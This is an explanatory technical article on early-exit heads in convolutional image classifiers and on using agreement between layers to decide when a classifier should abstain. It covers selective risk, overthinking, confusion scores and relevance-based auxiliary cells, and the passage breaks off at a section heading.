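# Using early-exit classifiers to decide when an image classifier should abstain

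## What are early exits, and what does it mean for a classifier to abstain?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Convolutional neural networks, for years the standard design, pass the picture through a long sequence of layers and use the same amount of computation whether it is easy or hard to classify. Early exiting reduces that computation on some pictures. Engineers attach small extra classifiers, or heads, to layers partway through the original network (the backbone), and when a head gives a confident enough label, the program skips the remaining layers. Abstention is a separate and older idea. A classifier abstains when it returns "no decision" instead of a label and leaves the picture to a fallback, which might be a larger model, a person or a safe default action. Early exits are relevant to abstention because a network with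 heads makes several predictions about each picture. If those predictions conflict, or if none is made with much confidence, that may be a reason not to trust the final one.

### From picture to label

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) gives the dimensions of every layer of GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest. The input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer slides 64 small filters across the grid. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and the strength of its response at every position forms a new grid, called a feature map. Later layers apply filters to the previous layer's feature maps, and pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The maps become smaller and more numerous through the network,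 from 64 maps of 112 by 112 after the first layer to 512 maps of 14 by 14 near the middle and 1,024 maps of 7 by 7 at the end.

The network then averages each of the last 1,024 maps down to one number. A linear layer, which is just a weighted sum for each class, turns those numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each class in the contest. Finally the softmax function converts the scores z into positive numbers that sum to 1:

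p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

The label is the class with the largest p.

A head applies much the same last steps to the feature maps of an earlier layer. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) built each head from a pooling step that shrinks every map to at most 4 by 4 and one fully connected linear layer. GoogLeNet's 512 maps of 14 by 14 hold about 100,000 numbers, so without pooling, a linear layer from those to 1,000 classes would need some 100 million weights, while the whole of GoogLeNet has about 7 million. Pooling to 4 by 4 cuts the 100 million to 8 million. In the networks that Kaya and colleagues modified, adding six heads made the network up to 18 times larger without pooling and at most about three times larger with it. The heads added little computation per picture because a single linear layer needs few floating-point operations (FLOPs, the usual unit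 of computation).

### Where heads came from

Heads were first used as training aids. A network learns by comparing its output with the correct label and passing a correction, the gradient, backwards from layer to layer. In a deep network, this correction can fade before it reaches the early layers. Szegedy and colleagues attached two heads to the middle of GoogLeNet so that extra corrections would start closer to the input. They gave the heads' errors a weight of 0.3 in the training objective and removed both heads after training. In the same month, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, put a classifier on every hidden layer and likened each one's output to that of a truncated network.

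Later results weakened the gradient explanation. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) reports that networks with and without heads trained almost identically until near the end, when the one with heads reached a slightly higher accuracy. It also reports that removing the lower of GoogLeNet's two heads did no harm. The paper proposes instead that heads act as regularisers, which discourage the network from fitting quirks of its training data. Researchers kept using heads despite the dispute about why they work. In 2025 the AISTATS conference gave *Deeply-Supervised Nets* its Test of Time award, and Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, recalled the original question as whether one could "force intermediate layers to learn classifiable features".

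Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, instead used heads to measure intermediate layers. Their probes are linear classifiers that read a layer without influencing it. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer network for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a probe after the first block of layers was wrong on 94% of validation images, one about halfway through on 69%, and one after the last block on 31%. Early heads are thus weak classifiers on a hard task, and when a very early head contradicts the final output, the head is most likely wrong.

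An early layer may still be enough for easier pictures, and work on saving computation exploits this. According to *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025), Panda and colleagues were the first to add exits to an already trained network, in 2016. In *BranchyNet*, Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) trained the heads and backbone together. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) designed a new backbone, MSDNet, around its heads. They motivated the design with two photographs of horses, one in a standard pose that a small model can handle and one from a rare viewpoint that needs a large model.

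### Frozen backbone or joint training

There are two main ways to train the heads. One is to take a finished backbone, freeze its weights and train only the heads. The other is to train everything jointly, by minimising a weighted sum of the errors at all outputs:

L = L(final) + Σᵢ αᵢ L(head i)

Freezing is cheap and leaves the backbone's predictions exactly as they were. Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020), in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*, add that it lets an engineer try out heads and remove them quickly, and even use decision trees as heads. The price is accuracy, since nothing ever pushed the frozen middle layers to produce features that a small classifier could use. Kaya and colleagues trained the same four networks both ways on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. Their best head was always the last of six, about 90% of the way through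 the computation:

| Backbone | Original accuracy | Best head, frozen backbone | Best head, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6% | 59.3% | 63.1% |
| ResNet-56 | 53.9% | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Wide ResNet | 60.3% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| MobileNet | 59.3% | 58.3% | 59.6% |

Joint training can also reduce the accuracy of the final output. When Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet together with a single head, that accuracy fell by up to 7%, and it fell more the earlier the head was placed. They suspect that training the head shapes early features to suit its own short-term predictions and destroys information that later layers would have used. The weights α may explain part of the difference from the table. Huang and colleagues weighted the head and the final output equally, while Kaya and colleagues started every head's weight at 0.01 and raised it only to the head's share of the total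 computation. But nobody has isolated the effect of the weights in these experiments, and the networks and datasets also differ.

Freezing the backbone also makes abstention easier to study. The backbone makes the same mistakes after the heads are added, so one can measure how many of them the heads detect. Joint training produces a different network with different mistakes.

### The exit rule, and why it never abstains

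In MSDNet, and in most work since, a picture leaves at the first head whose largest softmax probability exceeds a threshold:

exit at head k if max p(c) at head k > θₖ

BranchyNet uses entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), which is low when the probability is concentrated on one class. A picture exits when its entropy falls below a threshold. (The paper omits the minus sign from the formula, but the rule needs it.) What follows applies to either of the two measures.

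Suppose a network has two heads and a final output, and both heads have a threshold of 0.9. The first head gives a picture "cat" at 0.41 and the second gives it "dog" at 0.38, so the picture continues to the final output, which gives "deer" at 0.44. There are no more layers to run, so the program returns "deer". The three outputs named different classes and none came near the threshold, yet the picture gets a label just as a clear photograph of a deer would. Teerapittayanon and colleagues state that the last exit always classifies and so has no threshold. In their 110-layer ResNet, 44.7% of the test pictures reached that exit. Every test picture received a label, and overall accuracy was 79.2%, so about one label in five was wrong.

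Raising the thresholds does not help the classifier abstain, because it only sends more pictures to the last head. Huang and colleagues set their thresholds on validation data so that a planned share of pictures would exit at each head and the average computation would stay within a budget. They did not base them on how much error was acceptable.

### Abstention, coverage and selective risk

The idea of a classifier with a "reject option" goes back to work by Chow in 1957, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, note. The same two researchers had brought it to deep networks two years earlier. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The classifier f(x) names a class for the input x, and the selection function g(x) is 1 or 0. If g(x) = 1 the system returns f(x); if g(x) = 0 it returns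 "don't know". On a test set of m pictures, let eᵢ be 1 if f gives picture i the wrong label and 0 otherwise. Then

coverage = Σ g(xᵢ) / m

selective risk = Σ eᵢ g(xᵢ) / Σ g(xᵢ)

Coverage is the share of pictures that receive a label, and selective risk is the error rate among those pictures. Neither is informative alone, because a system can reach a very low selective risk by labeling almost no pictures. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two usual ways to handle the trade-off: setting a maximum risk and seeking the highest coverage, or setting a minimum coverage and seeking the lowest risk. SelectiveNet uses the second approach and trains f and g together for a user-specified coverage.

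The simplest g needs no heads at all. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the final output gives its top class. The system abstains when

MSP(x) = max p(c) < θ

which amounts to giving the last exit the threshold that BranchyNet leaves out. Some papers call the same quantity softmax response or maximal softmax response. It is not a trustworthy probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%. In technical terms the softmax output is often badly calibrated: its stated confidence does not match how often it is right. Abstention only needs the ranking to be useful, however, with wrong answers tending to score lower than right ones, and they do tend to.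 In Geifman and El-Yaniv's test on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the network was wrong on about 6.5% of pictures when it answered all of them. With an MSP threshold it answered 96.0% of them with 4.9% error, 84.7% with 1.5%, or 78.6% with 0.9%.

### Which inputs call for "no decision"

A *misclassified* input comes from the expected distribution and belongs to a known class, but the network assigns it the wrong label. The horse from the rare viewpoint could be one, and a larger model might classify it correctly. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is unlike the training data and usually belongs to none of the known classes, like a handwritten letter given to a digit classifier. A larger digit classifier would not help, because every label it could return is wrong.

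Corrupted and ambiguous pictures are harder to categorize. A blurred or noisy horse is still a horse, so a correct label exists, yet Hendrycks and Gimpel include realistic distortion among their ways of producing OOD inputs. Ambiguous pictures are hard for people too. Szegedy and colleagues show a Siberian husky beside an Eskimo dog, which are separate ImageNet classes that only an expert may be able to tell apart. "Misclassified" describes an outcome, while the other terms describe the picture, so a blurred husky may be corrupted and ambiguous but, by luck, correctly classified. If a system abstains on that picture, the abstention is usually counted as needless, even if it was sensible to be cautious.

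### A worked example

Take 1,000 pictures from the expected distribution. The backbone labels 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. Some abstention rule, whatever it may be, produces these counts:

| | Gets a label | "No decision" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Backbone wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 895/1,000, or 89.5%. Selective risk is 40/895, or 4.5%, down from 10% when the backbone answers everything. The *detection rate*, the share of the backbone's errors on which the system abstains, is 60/100, or 60%. The *false-abstention rate*, the share of the backbone's correct answers that the system withholds, is 45/900, or 5%.

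Of the 105 abstentions, 45 were needless, because the 5% false-abstention rate applies to the correctly classified pictures, which outnumber the errors. With a better backbone that misclassifies only 20 of 1,000 pictures, the same rule at the same two rates catches 12 errors and withholds 49 correct answers, so about four in five abstentions are needless.

Selective risk also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the system also receives 100 OOD pictures along with the original 1,000 and abstains on 70 of them. The other 30 get labels that are bound to be wrong, so selective risk rises to 70/925, or 7.6%, even though the abstention rule hasn't changed. Early exits can also raise selective risk, because a head may mislabel a picture that the backbone would have labeled correctly. If this happens to 10 of the 855 pictures in the table, selective risk on the original 1,000 becomes 50/895, or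 5.6%. The detection and false-abstention rates stay the same because they refer to the backbone's answers.

### The same rates under opposite names

Papers disagree about which pictures count as "positive". Aketi, Panda and Roy (2020), in *Relevant-features based Auxiliary Cells for Energy Efficient Detection of Natural Errors*, added a "No Decision" output to an already trained backbone and called its correct answers positives and its errors negatives. By that definition, the 60% detection rate above is a true negative rate, and the 5% false-abstention rate is a false negative rate. If errors are the positives, the same two numbers are a true positive rate and a false positive rate. The most confusing term is "false positive rate", which for this one system is 5% if errors are the positives and 40% if correct answers are. The common OOD measure FPR95 is closer to the second usage because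 it treats in-distribution inputs as the positives. It is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

AUROC, the area under a curve that plots true against false positive rates, is the same whichever group is called positive. It equals the probability that a score ranks a random bad input as more suspect than a random good one, so chance gives 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common summary, changes with the choice of positive group. Hendrycks and Gimpel computed it both ways for MSP on CIFAR-10, where the network was wrong on 5% of test pictures, and got 100% with correct answers as positives and 43% with errors as positives.

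## Why do a network's layers disagree more when its answer is wrong?

Part of the reason is that when the final output is right, every head that is also right agrees with it. When the final output is wrong, a head agrees only if it makes the same mistake, and it could usually give many other labels instead. Even moderately accurate heads therefore tend to agree with right answers more often than with wrong ones. Another reason, Kaya and colleagues argued, is that many wrong answers replace a right one that an earlier layer had already reached.

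Each of their four networks had six heads, attached to the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the total computation. They tested all four on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their most detailed results come from VGG-16 with a frozen backbone on Tiny ImageNet, where it classified 59% of 10,000 test pictures correctly.

### Overthinking

In "Shallow-Deep Networks", a network *overthinks* a picture if at least one early-exit head gives the right label. Overthinking is always wasteful, because the layers after that head were unnecessary, and it is also destructive if the final output is wrong. The table sorts the VGG-16 test pictures by which output was the first to be right.

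| First right output | Share of pictures | Of these, final output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 24% | 3% |
| Head 2 | 15% | 4% |
| Head 3 | 14% | 3% |
| Head 4 | 6% | 2% |
| Head 5 | 8% | 3% |
| Head 6 | 4% | 1% |
| Final output | 4% | 0% |
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 41% |

If every image could exit at the first head that classifies it correctly, average computation would fall by 43% and accuracy would rise from 59% to 75%. The 16-point gain comes from destructive overthinking, where an earlier head has the right label but the network's final answer is wrong. This accounted for about two in five errors, and about half in the worst network. The gain averaged 4 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet. No real system can exit this way, because it would have to know the right label in advance.

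Researchers have since applied the term "overthinking" to language models that write out their reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) divides overthinking in these models into "verbose" and "harmful" kinds, which correspond to the wasteful and destructive kinds here.

### The confusion score

A deployed system cannot see which head is right, but it can see how far the heads are from the final output. Kaya and colleagues turned this into a *confusion score*. For each head i they took the L1 distance between its probabilities and the final ones, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all classes, and then added up the heads:

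Dᵢ(x) = Σ_c |p_final(c) − pᵢ(c)|

C(x) = Σᵢ Dᵢ(x)

The confusion score was then normalised by subtracting the mean score on the training pictures, μ, and dividing by the standard deviation, σ. A normalised score of 1 means that confusion is one standard deviation above the training mean.

Suppose a network has two heads and three classes (cat, dog and deer), with μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.5. It produces these probabilities for three pictures:

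| Picture | Head 1 | Head 2 | Final output | C | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 2.20 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.92 | 1.8 |

For picture B, head 1 contributes 0.60 + 0.55 + 0.05 = 1.20 and head 2 contributes 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 1.00. Pictures A and B have the same maximum softmax probability (MSP), 0.80, so an MSP threshold cannot separate them. The confusion score does, because both heads classify B as a dog. For picture C, the score is high even though all three outputs predict "cat", because the heads were less confident than the final output. The score has this weakness because it measures the distance between probabilities, which can be large even when two outputs agree on the label.

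On the VGG-16 test images, the normalised confusion score averaged −0.29 when the final output was right and 0.71 when it was wrong. MSP averaged 0.93 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones. Kaya and colleagues found that 228 of the 4,135 errors (5.5%) had less confusion than the average right answer, while 980 (24%) had a higher MSP. They concluded that confusion misses fewer errors than confidence does.

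This comparison is weak because the two thresholds may withhold very different numbers of right answers. MSP cannot exceed 1, and on right answers it is usually close to 1, with a tail of low values. If nine of ten right answers have an MSP of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.39, the mean is 0.93, and a threshold there withholds only one of the ten. If confusion scores are spread evenly around their mean, a threshold at that mean withholds five of ten. The second threshold could catch more errors simply because it abstains far more often. A fair test sets both thresholds to the same false-abstention rate or compares AUROC, which takes all thresholds into account. Few people would use a threshold that withholds close to half of the right answers.

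### How likely is an error when the outputs disagree?

The averages show that disagreement is more common on wrong answers. What a user needs to know is the reverse: given disagreement, how likely is it that the answer is wrong? Let e be the backbone's error rate, d_W the share of its wrong answers on which the outputs disagree, and d_R the same share for its right answers. Out of all pictures, a fraction e · d_W are wrong with disagreement and (1 − e) · d_R are right with disagreement. Bayes' rule divides the first by the total:

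P(wrong | disagree) = e · d_W / (e · d_W + (1 − e) · d_R)

If the system abstains whenever the outputs disagree, d_W is its detection rate and d_R its false-abstention rate.

Disagreement with a weak early head is mostly a sign that the head is weak, as the VGG-16 table shows. Head 1 and the final output were both right on 24 − 3 = 21% of pictures. The final output was right on 59%, so head 1 disagreed with it on the other 38%, nearly two-thirds of its right answers. Even if head 1 also disagreed with every wrong answer, the chance of an error given disagreement would be 41/(41 + 38), or 52%, compared with 41% across all pictures.

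Better rules draw on several layers. In Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, which built on the overthinking result, a checker raised an alarm on 60.56% of wrong answers and 2.04% of right ones. Those rates would give the following results for backbones of different accuracy:

| Backbone error rate | Share of pictures with an alarm | Chance that an alarm is right | Error rate among the rest |
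|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9% | 77% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 23% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.04% |

The pattern is easier to see in odds:

P(wrong | disagree) / P(right | disagree) = [e / (1 − e)] × [d_W / d_R]

The first factor describes the backbone, and the second describes the signal and is about 30 here. If the backbone's error rate is below about 3%, right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than 30 to 1, and most alarms are false. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects computer intrusions. Because intrusions are rare, he estimated that a useful detector might need a false alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000.

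The table assumes that the two alarm rates stay fixed as the backbone improves, which is unlikely to hold exactly. A better backbone may have better intermediate layers and so fewer false alarms, but its remaining errors may also be the ones on which all its layers agree. Alarms that are usually wrong can still be useful. In the second row, the system abstains on 2.6% of the pictures and cuts its error rate by more than half. That may be worthwhile if the fallback is a larger model, but a person who finds that three in four alarms were needless may well stop paying attention.

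### A lost answer or a hard picture?

The link between disagreement and error has two possible explanations. One is that noise in the deeper layers corrupts an early correct prediction, which Montello and colleagues repeat in their survey as the standard account. The other is that the image is simply hard. The outputs then switch between plausible classes, and with seven outputs there is a fair chance that one of them is right. If the first explanation holds, a system might recover the correct answer by returning an earlier head's label. If the second holds, the earlier label deserves no more trust than the final one, and the sensible response is to abstain.

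Later layers can lose a right answer that an earlier head found. Kaya and colleagues demonstrated this with a *backdoored* VGG-16, a network that someone has trained to label any picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On pictures with the square, the fourth head was still right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final output 12%. The later layers overwrote right answers here, but someone had trained them to. The evidence for ordinary pictures is thinner. Out of 10,000 pictures, Kaya and colleagues found 46 that only the first head got right. Heat maps for one of them suggest that the head relied on the overall shape of a banana, while the final output relied on its exposed top and classified it as ice cream. This is suggestive, but Kaya and colleagues selected these pictures because only the first head was right. The heads also gave the lost answers a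 probability of about 0.3 on average, against about 0.6 for other right answers, so the lost answers look more like lucky guesses.

If the lost answers were more than luck, it should be possible to recover many of them. In *Zero Time Waste*, Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues (2021) trained a system to combine each head's prediction with those of all earlier heads. They report that over 60% of the errors of a VGG-16 with independent heads were avoidable in hindsight, but the accuracies they give, 71.5% without hindsight and 82.9% with it, imply 40%. Their combined system reached 73.6%, a gain of about 2 of the possible 11 points. *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (2023) reports a similarly small gain in final accuracy from two changes to the outputs of MSDNet. The changes greatly reduced overthinking, but mostly because fewer pictures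 were classified correctly by any head. The network lost fewer right answers from one head to the next, but it also gained fewer. I take this as evidence that much of the supposed loss is unavoidable if later layers are to correct earlier ones.

The case for the second reading rests largely on *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021), which measured how late a network settles on its answer. At each layer, the paper took the most common label among the 30 training pictures whose features were most similar to the test picture's. The *prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which all these labels match the final output, so a high depth means that layers kept disagreeing until late. Pictures with a high depth were misclassified more often, and 250 networks trained on different random parts of the data tended to give them different labels.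 Disagreement within one network thus goes together with disagreement between networks, as one would expect if the picture itself were hard. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still uses prediction depth to measure how hard a picture is for a network.

Baldock and colleagues also found that hard pictures differ in ways that matter for abstention:

- Some resemble both their own class and another. The early layers favour the right class and the later ones switch to the wrong one, so disagreement gives a useful warning.
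- Some look like a different class from the start, such as birds in flight against a blue sky, which resemble airplanes. Every layer gives the same wrong label, and disagreement gives no warning.
- Some are unclear photographs or rare subtypes. The early layers are unsure, and the later ones often arrive at the right label, so disagreement causes a false alarm.

For the 100 most extreme CIFAR-10 pictures of the first kind, a middle layer was right 98% of the time and the full network only 25%. This is the most striking evidence that later layers can lose a correct answer on ordinary pictures, but the result is partly due to how Baldock and colleagues chose the pictures. They looked for pictures whose early-layer predictions matched the true label in networks trained on them and contradicted the final output in networks not trained on them. A deployed system could not select pictures this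 way because it does not have their true labels.

In *Vertical Fusion*, Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier on each of the 12 layers of a vision transformer, a newer design that does not use convolutions. Across 16 datasets, at least one earlier layer was right on 18% to 76% of the last layer's errors. This share depends partly on the number of classes. It was 69% with two classes, where any layer that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, and 18% with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The second-to-last layer alone accounted for about two-thirds of the ImageNet share, so these errors look more like answers that were still changing near the end of the network than correct early answers that later layers overturned. Datasets with more of these recoverable errors had less disagreement between layers, with a correlation of −0.77. However, the study measured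 disagreement only on pictures that both layers got wrong, so the correlation is little evidence of whether disagreement can identify the recoverable errors within a dataset.

Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, followed CIFAR-10 pictures through a ResNet with a head on each of its 54 blocks. On test pictures that the network got wrong, the heads became increasingly confident in the wrong class with depth. The researchers suggest that this may explain why destructive overthinking occurs mainly at the first heads. Adding heads late in a network may therefore do little for abstention, because late heads mostly repeat the final mistake. The confidence curves are averages over many pictures, though, and would look much the same whether the early heads had been right or merely unsure.

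Results from language models are mixed on whether a system should return to an earlier answer. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) reports that models that read both text and images change their predictions abruptly at similar depths whether they end up right or wrong, so a change alone does not show that a model has abandoned a correct answer. The direction of the change does distinguish the two cases, and the paper's method uses it to restore the earlier prediction when later layers have overridden it. But *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) found that when early and late layers of clinical text classifiers conflicted, a correction was as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one, and the paper recommends leaving such predictions unchanged.

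If disagreement mostly marks hard inputs, it may also be redundant with MSP, which tends to be low on those inputs too. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) found this kind of overlap on ImageNet, though in signals from the last feature layer rather than in disagreement between heads. Comparing a picture with its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the signal alone, but by only about 0.2 when they combined it with MSP. Signals from several layers may do better. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026), a linear classifier that used layer-by-layer features beat MSP in nearly all settings, and by the most where MSP was worst calibrated. That study tested language models on multiple-choice questions, so it remains open whether the heads of an image classifier hold the same kind of extra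 information.

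## How can agreement between heads be turned into a "no decision" output?

Aketi and colleagues built the most direct version of this idea in 2020. They attached heads to two neighbouring layers of a trained backbone, and the system returned "no decision" whenever the heads predicted different classes. The same heads could also end the computation early on easy images. They called each head a Relevant-features based Auxiliary Cell because it uses only some of its layer's feature maps, with different ones for each class.

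### Which feature maps matter for a class?

A middle layer of VGG-16 produces 256 or 512 feature maps, and an ordinary linear head uses all of them for every class. Aketi and colleagues ranked the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation to choose a short list for each class. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed this method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show which pixels a classifier had relied on.

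The method starts from the network's output score for a class and works backwards. At each step, every neuron's share of the score (its relevance) is divided among the neurons that fed into it, according to how much each contributed. The total stays the same at every layer:

f(x) = Σ R(last layer) = … = Σ R(first layer)

This condition still allows many ways of dividing the relevance, some of them useless. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so that no input can ever count as evidence against it. Aketi and colleagues used the "alpha-beta" rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, neuron i has activation xᵢ and feeds neuron j through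 a weight wᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ α (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σᵢ(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ − β (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σᵢ(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ ] Rⱼ

where ⁺ and ⁻ keep only the positive or only the negative part, and α − β = 1 so that the total is preserved. The heads use α = 2 and β = 1, a setting that Samek and colleagues recommend because it gives sharp heat maps and lets relevance be negative.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 has three inputs, which contribute 3, 1 and −2. The two positive inputs share 2 units of relevance in the ratio 3 to 1, so they get 1.5 and 0.5. The negative input gets −1, and the total is still 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the inputs would get 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the evidence against the class would disappear.

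To rank the maps of a layer, Aketi and colleagues propagated relevance back to that layer for the training pictures and reduced each map's relevance to a single number. Averaging these numbers over all the pictures of one class gives one row of a matrix, with a row for each class and a column for each feature map. Here is an invented matrix for three classes and five maps:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Map 5 | Top 2 |
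|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1, 4 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2, 4 |
| Deer | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 3, 5 |

Each class's short list contains the k maps with the highest values in that class's row. Lists can overlap, and here the cat and dog lists share map 4.

Researchers have since used much the same matrix to study what individual filters do. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) uses its columns instead of its rows to find the classes for which a given filter is most relevant on average. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) computes the relevance of each filter to each cell type in a network that takes DNA sequences as input.

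The rows may be less specific to their classes than the invented example suggests. If α = 1 and β = 0, each layer the relevance passes through multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proves that a long product of such matrices approaches one that turns every starting point into the same pattern, up to a scaling factor, so the early layers receive nearly the same relevance whichever class it started from. The proof does not cover α = 2 and β = 1, but tests in the same paper on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 found the same convergence at that setting. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a newer theory of why such methods respond so little when the network's weights are randomised.

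The damage to the heads is probably limited. Relevance crosses about half of VGG-16 to reach them, but only two or three layers of ResNet-34. Each row also comes from pictures of a different class, which activate different maps. A classifier that uses a badly chosen list still learns from the true labels, so it loses accuracy but does not become meaningless. Comparing these heads with heads that use randomly chosen maps would show how much the ranking adds.

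### One small classifier per class

Each head consists of as many linear classifiers as there are classes. The classifier for class c uses only the k maps on that class's list, hc, and separates pictures of class c from all the rest:

s(c) = σ(wc · hc + bc), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A head's label is the class with the highest score, and that score is its confidence. A softmax head must divide its confidence among the known classes even if the picture resembles none of them. One-against-the-rest scores don't have to sum to one, so all ten can be low at once.

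The short lists also keep the heads small. If a layer has 256 maps, each 8 by 8, a linear classifier needs 16,384 weights per class to use all of them and 4,096 to use 64. For CIFAR-10, the two heads add 0.08 million weights to a VGG-16 with 33.6 million. The largest addition among the five networks that Aketi and colleagues tested is 0.82 million weights, to a ResNet-34 with 21.3 million.

### The decision rule

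The backbone runs as far as the second head, and then:

1. If the heads name different classes, the system stops and returns "no decision".
2. If they name the same class and both are confident, it stops and returns that class.
3. If they name the same class without enough confidence, it runs the remaining layers. It returns the class if the final output names it too, and "no decision" otherwise.

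The component that compares confidence with a threshold and switches on the later layers follows *Conditional Deep Learning for Energy-Efficient and Enhanced Pattern Recognition* (Panda et al., 2015), which put a linear classifier on each convolutional layer. In that design, an image moved on to the next stage if no head was confident yet, and the "no decision" branches are an addition to it.

Four invented pictures of horses show each outcome, with a threshold of 0.9:

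| Picture | Head at layer 7 | Head at layer 8 | Final output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pose | horse, 0.96 | horse, 0.98 | not computed | "horse" |
| Rare viewpoint | deer, 0.55 | horse, 0.61 | not computed | no decision |
| In fog | horse, 0.68 | horse, 0.80 | horse | "horse" |
| Behind a fence | horse, 0.62 | horse, 0.71 | deer | no decision |

For the horse from the rare viewpoint, the system abstains before computing the final output, which might well have been right. For the horse behind the fence, two heads predicted the right label, but the prediction became wrong after a later layer. The system has no way to determine which output is correct, so it returns neither label.

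Low confidence alone never leads to "no decision". If both heads and the final output predict "horse" with confidence 0.4, the classifier labels the picture a horse. The rule also doesn't help when all the outputs make the same mistake. In Baldock and colleagues' study, every layer classifies certain birds as airplanes. If both heads were confident, these pictures would exit early with the wrong label, before the final output was computed.

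### Why stop when the heads disagree?

Most systems that compare heads keep computing when the heads disagree. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes two such rules for language models. In one, an input exits once several consecutive heads make the same prediction, and in the other it exits once enough heads vote for one class. Without agreement, the input continues to the next layer.

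*SQUAD* (Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to several separate networks, each with its own heads. At each depth, the heads vote in order of how much computation they need. If a majority predicts the same class, the system computes a lower bound on the majority's average confidence and answers if the bound exceeds a threshold. If no majority is possible, the image goes on to the next set of heads. At the last set, the system must make a prediction, so it never abstains.

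Aketi and colleagues instead stop when two heads disagree, which saves the computation of the remaining layers but gives up any correct answer those layers would have produced. This is reasonable if the remaining layers would seldom classify such pictures correctly. In their own CIFAR-10 results, however, the full backbone correctly classified most of the pictures that received "no decision". The fallback then has to classify pictures that the rest of the network could have handled. When the fallback is a person, running the remaining layers first would take little effort compared with human review.

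Agreement is also informative only if the heads could have disagreed. Gambella and colleagues warn that when all the voting heads make the same errors, which is most likely at the very early layers, a quorum "will merely reinforce a wrong decision". They therefore use networks with independent weights and search for combinations whose heads make different predictions at every depth. In Aketi and colleagues' design, the two heads sit on adjacent layers of a single network, and the second head's features are all computed from those available to the first, so their mistakes are bound to overlap a good deal.

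### Where to put the heads, and how to set them

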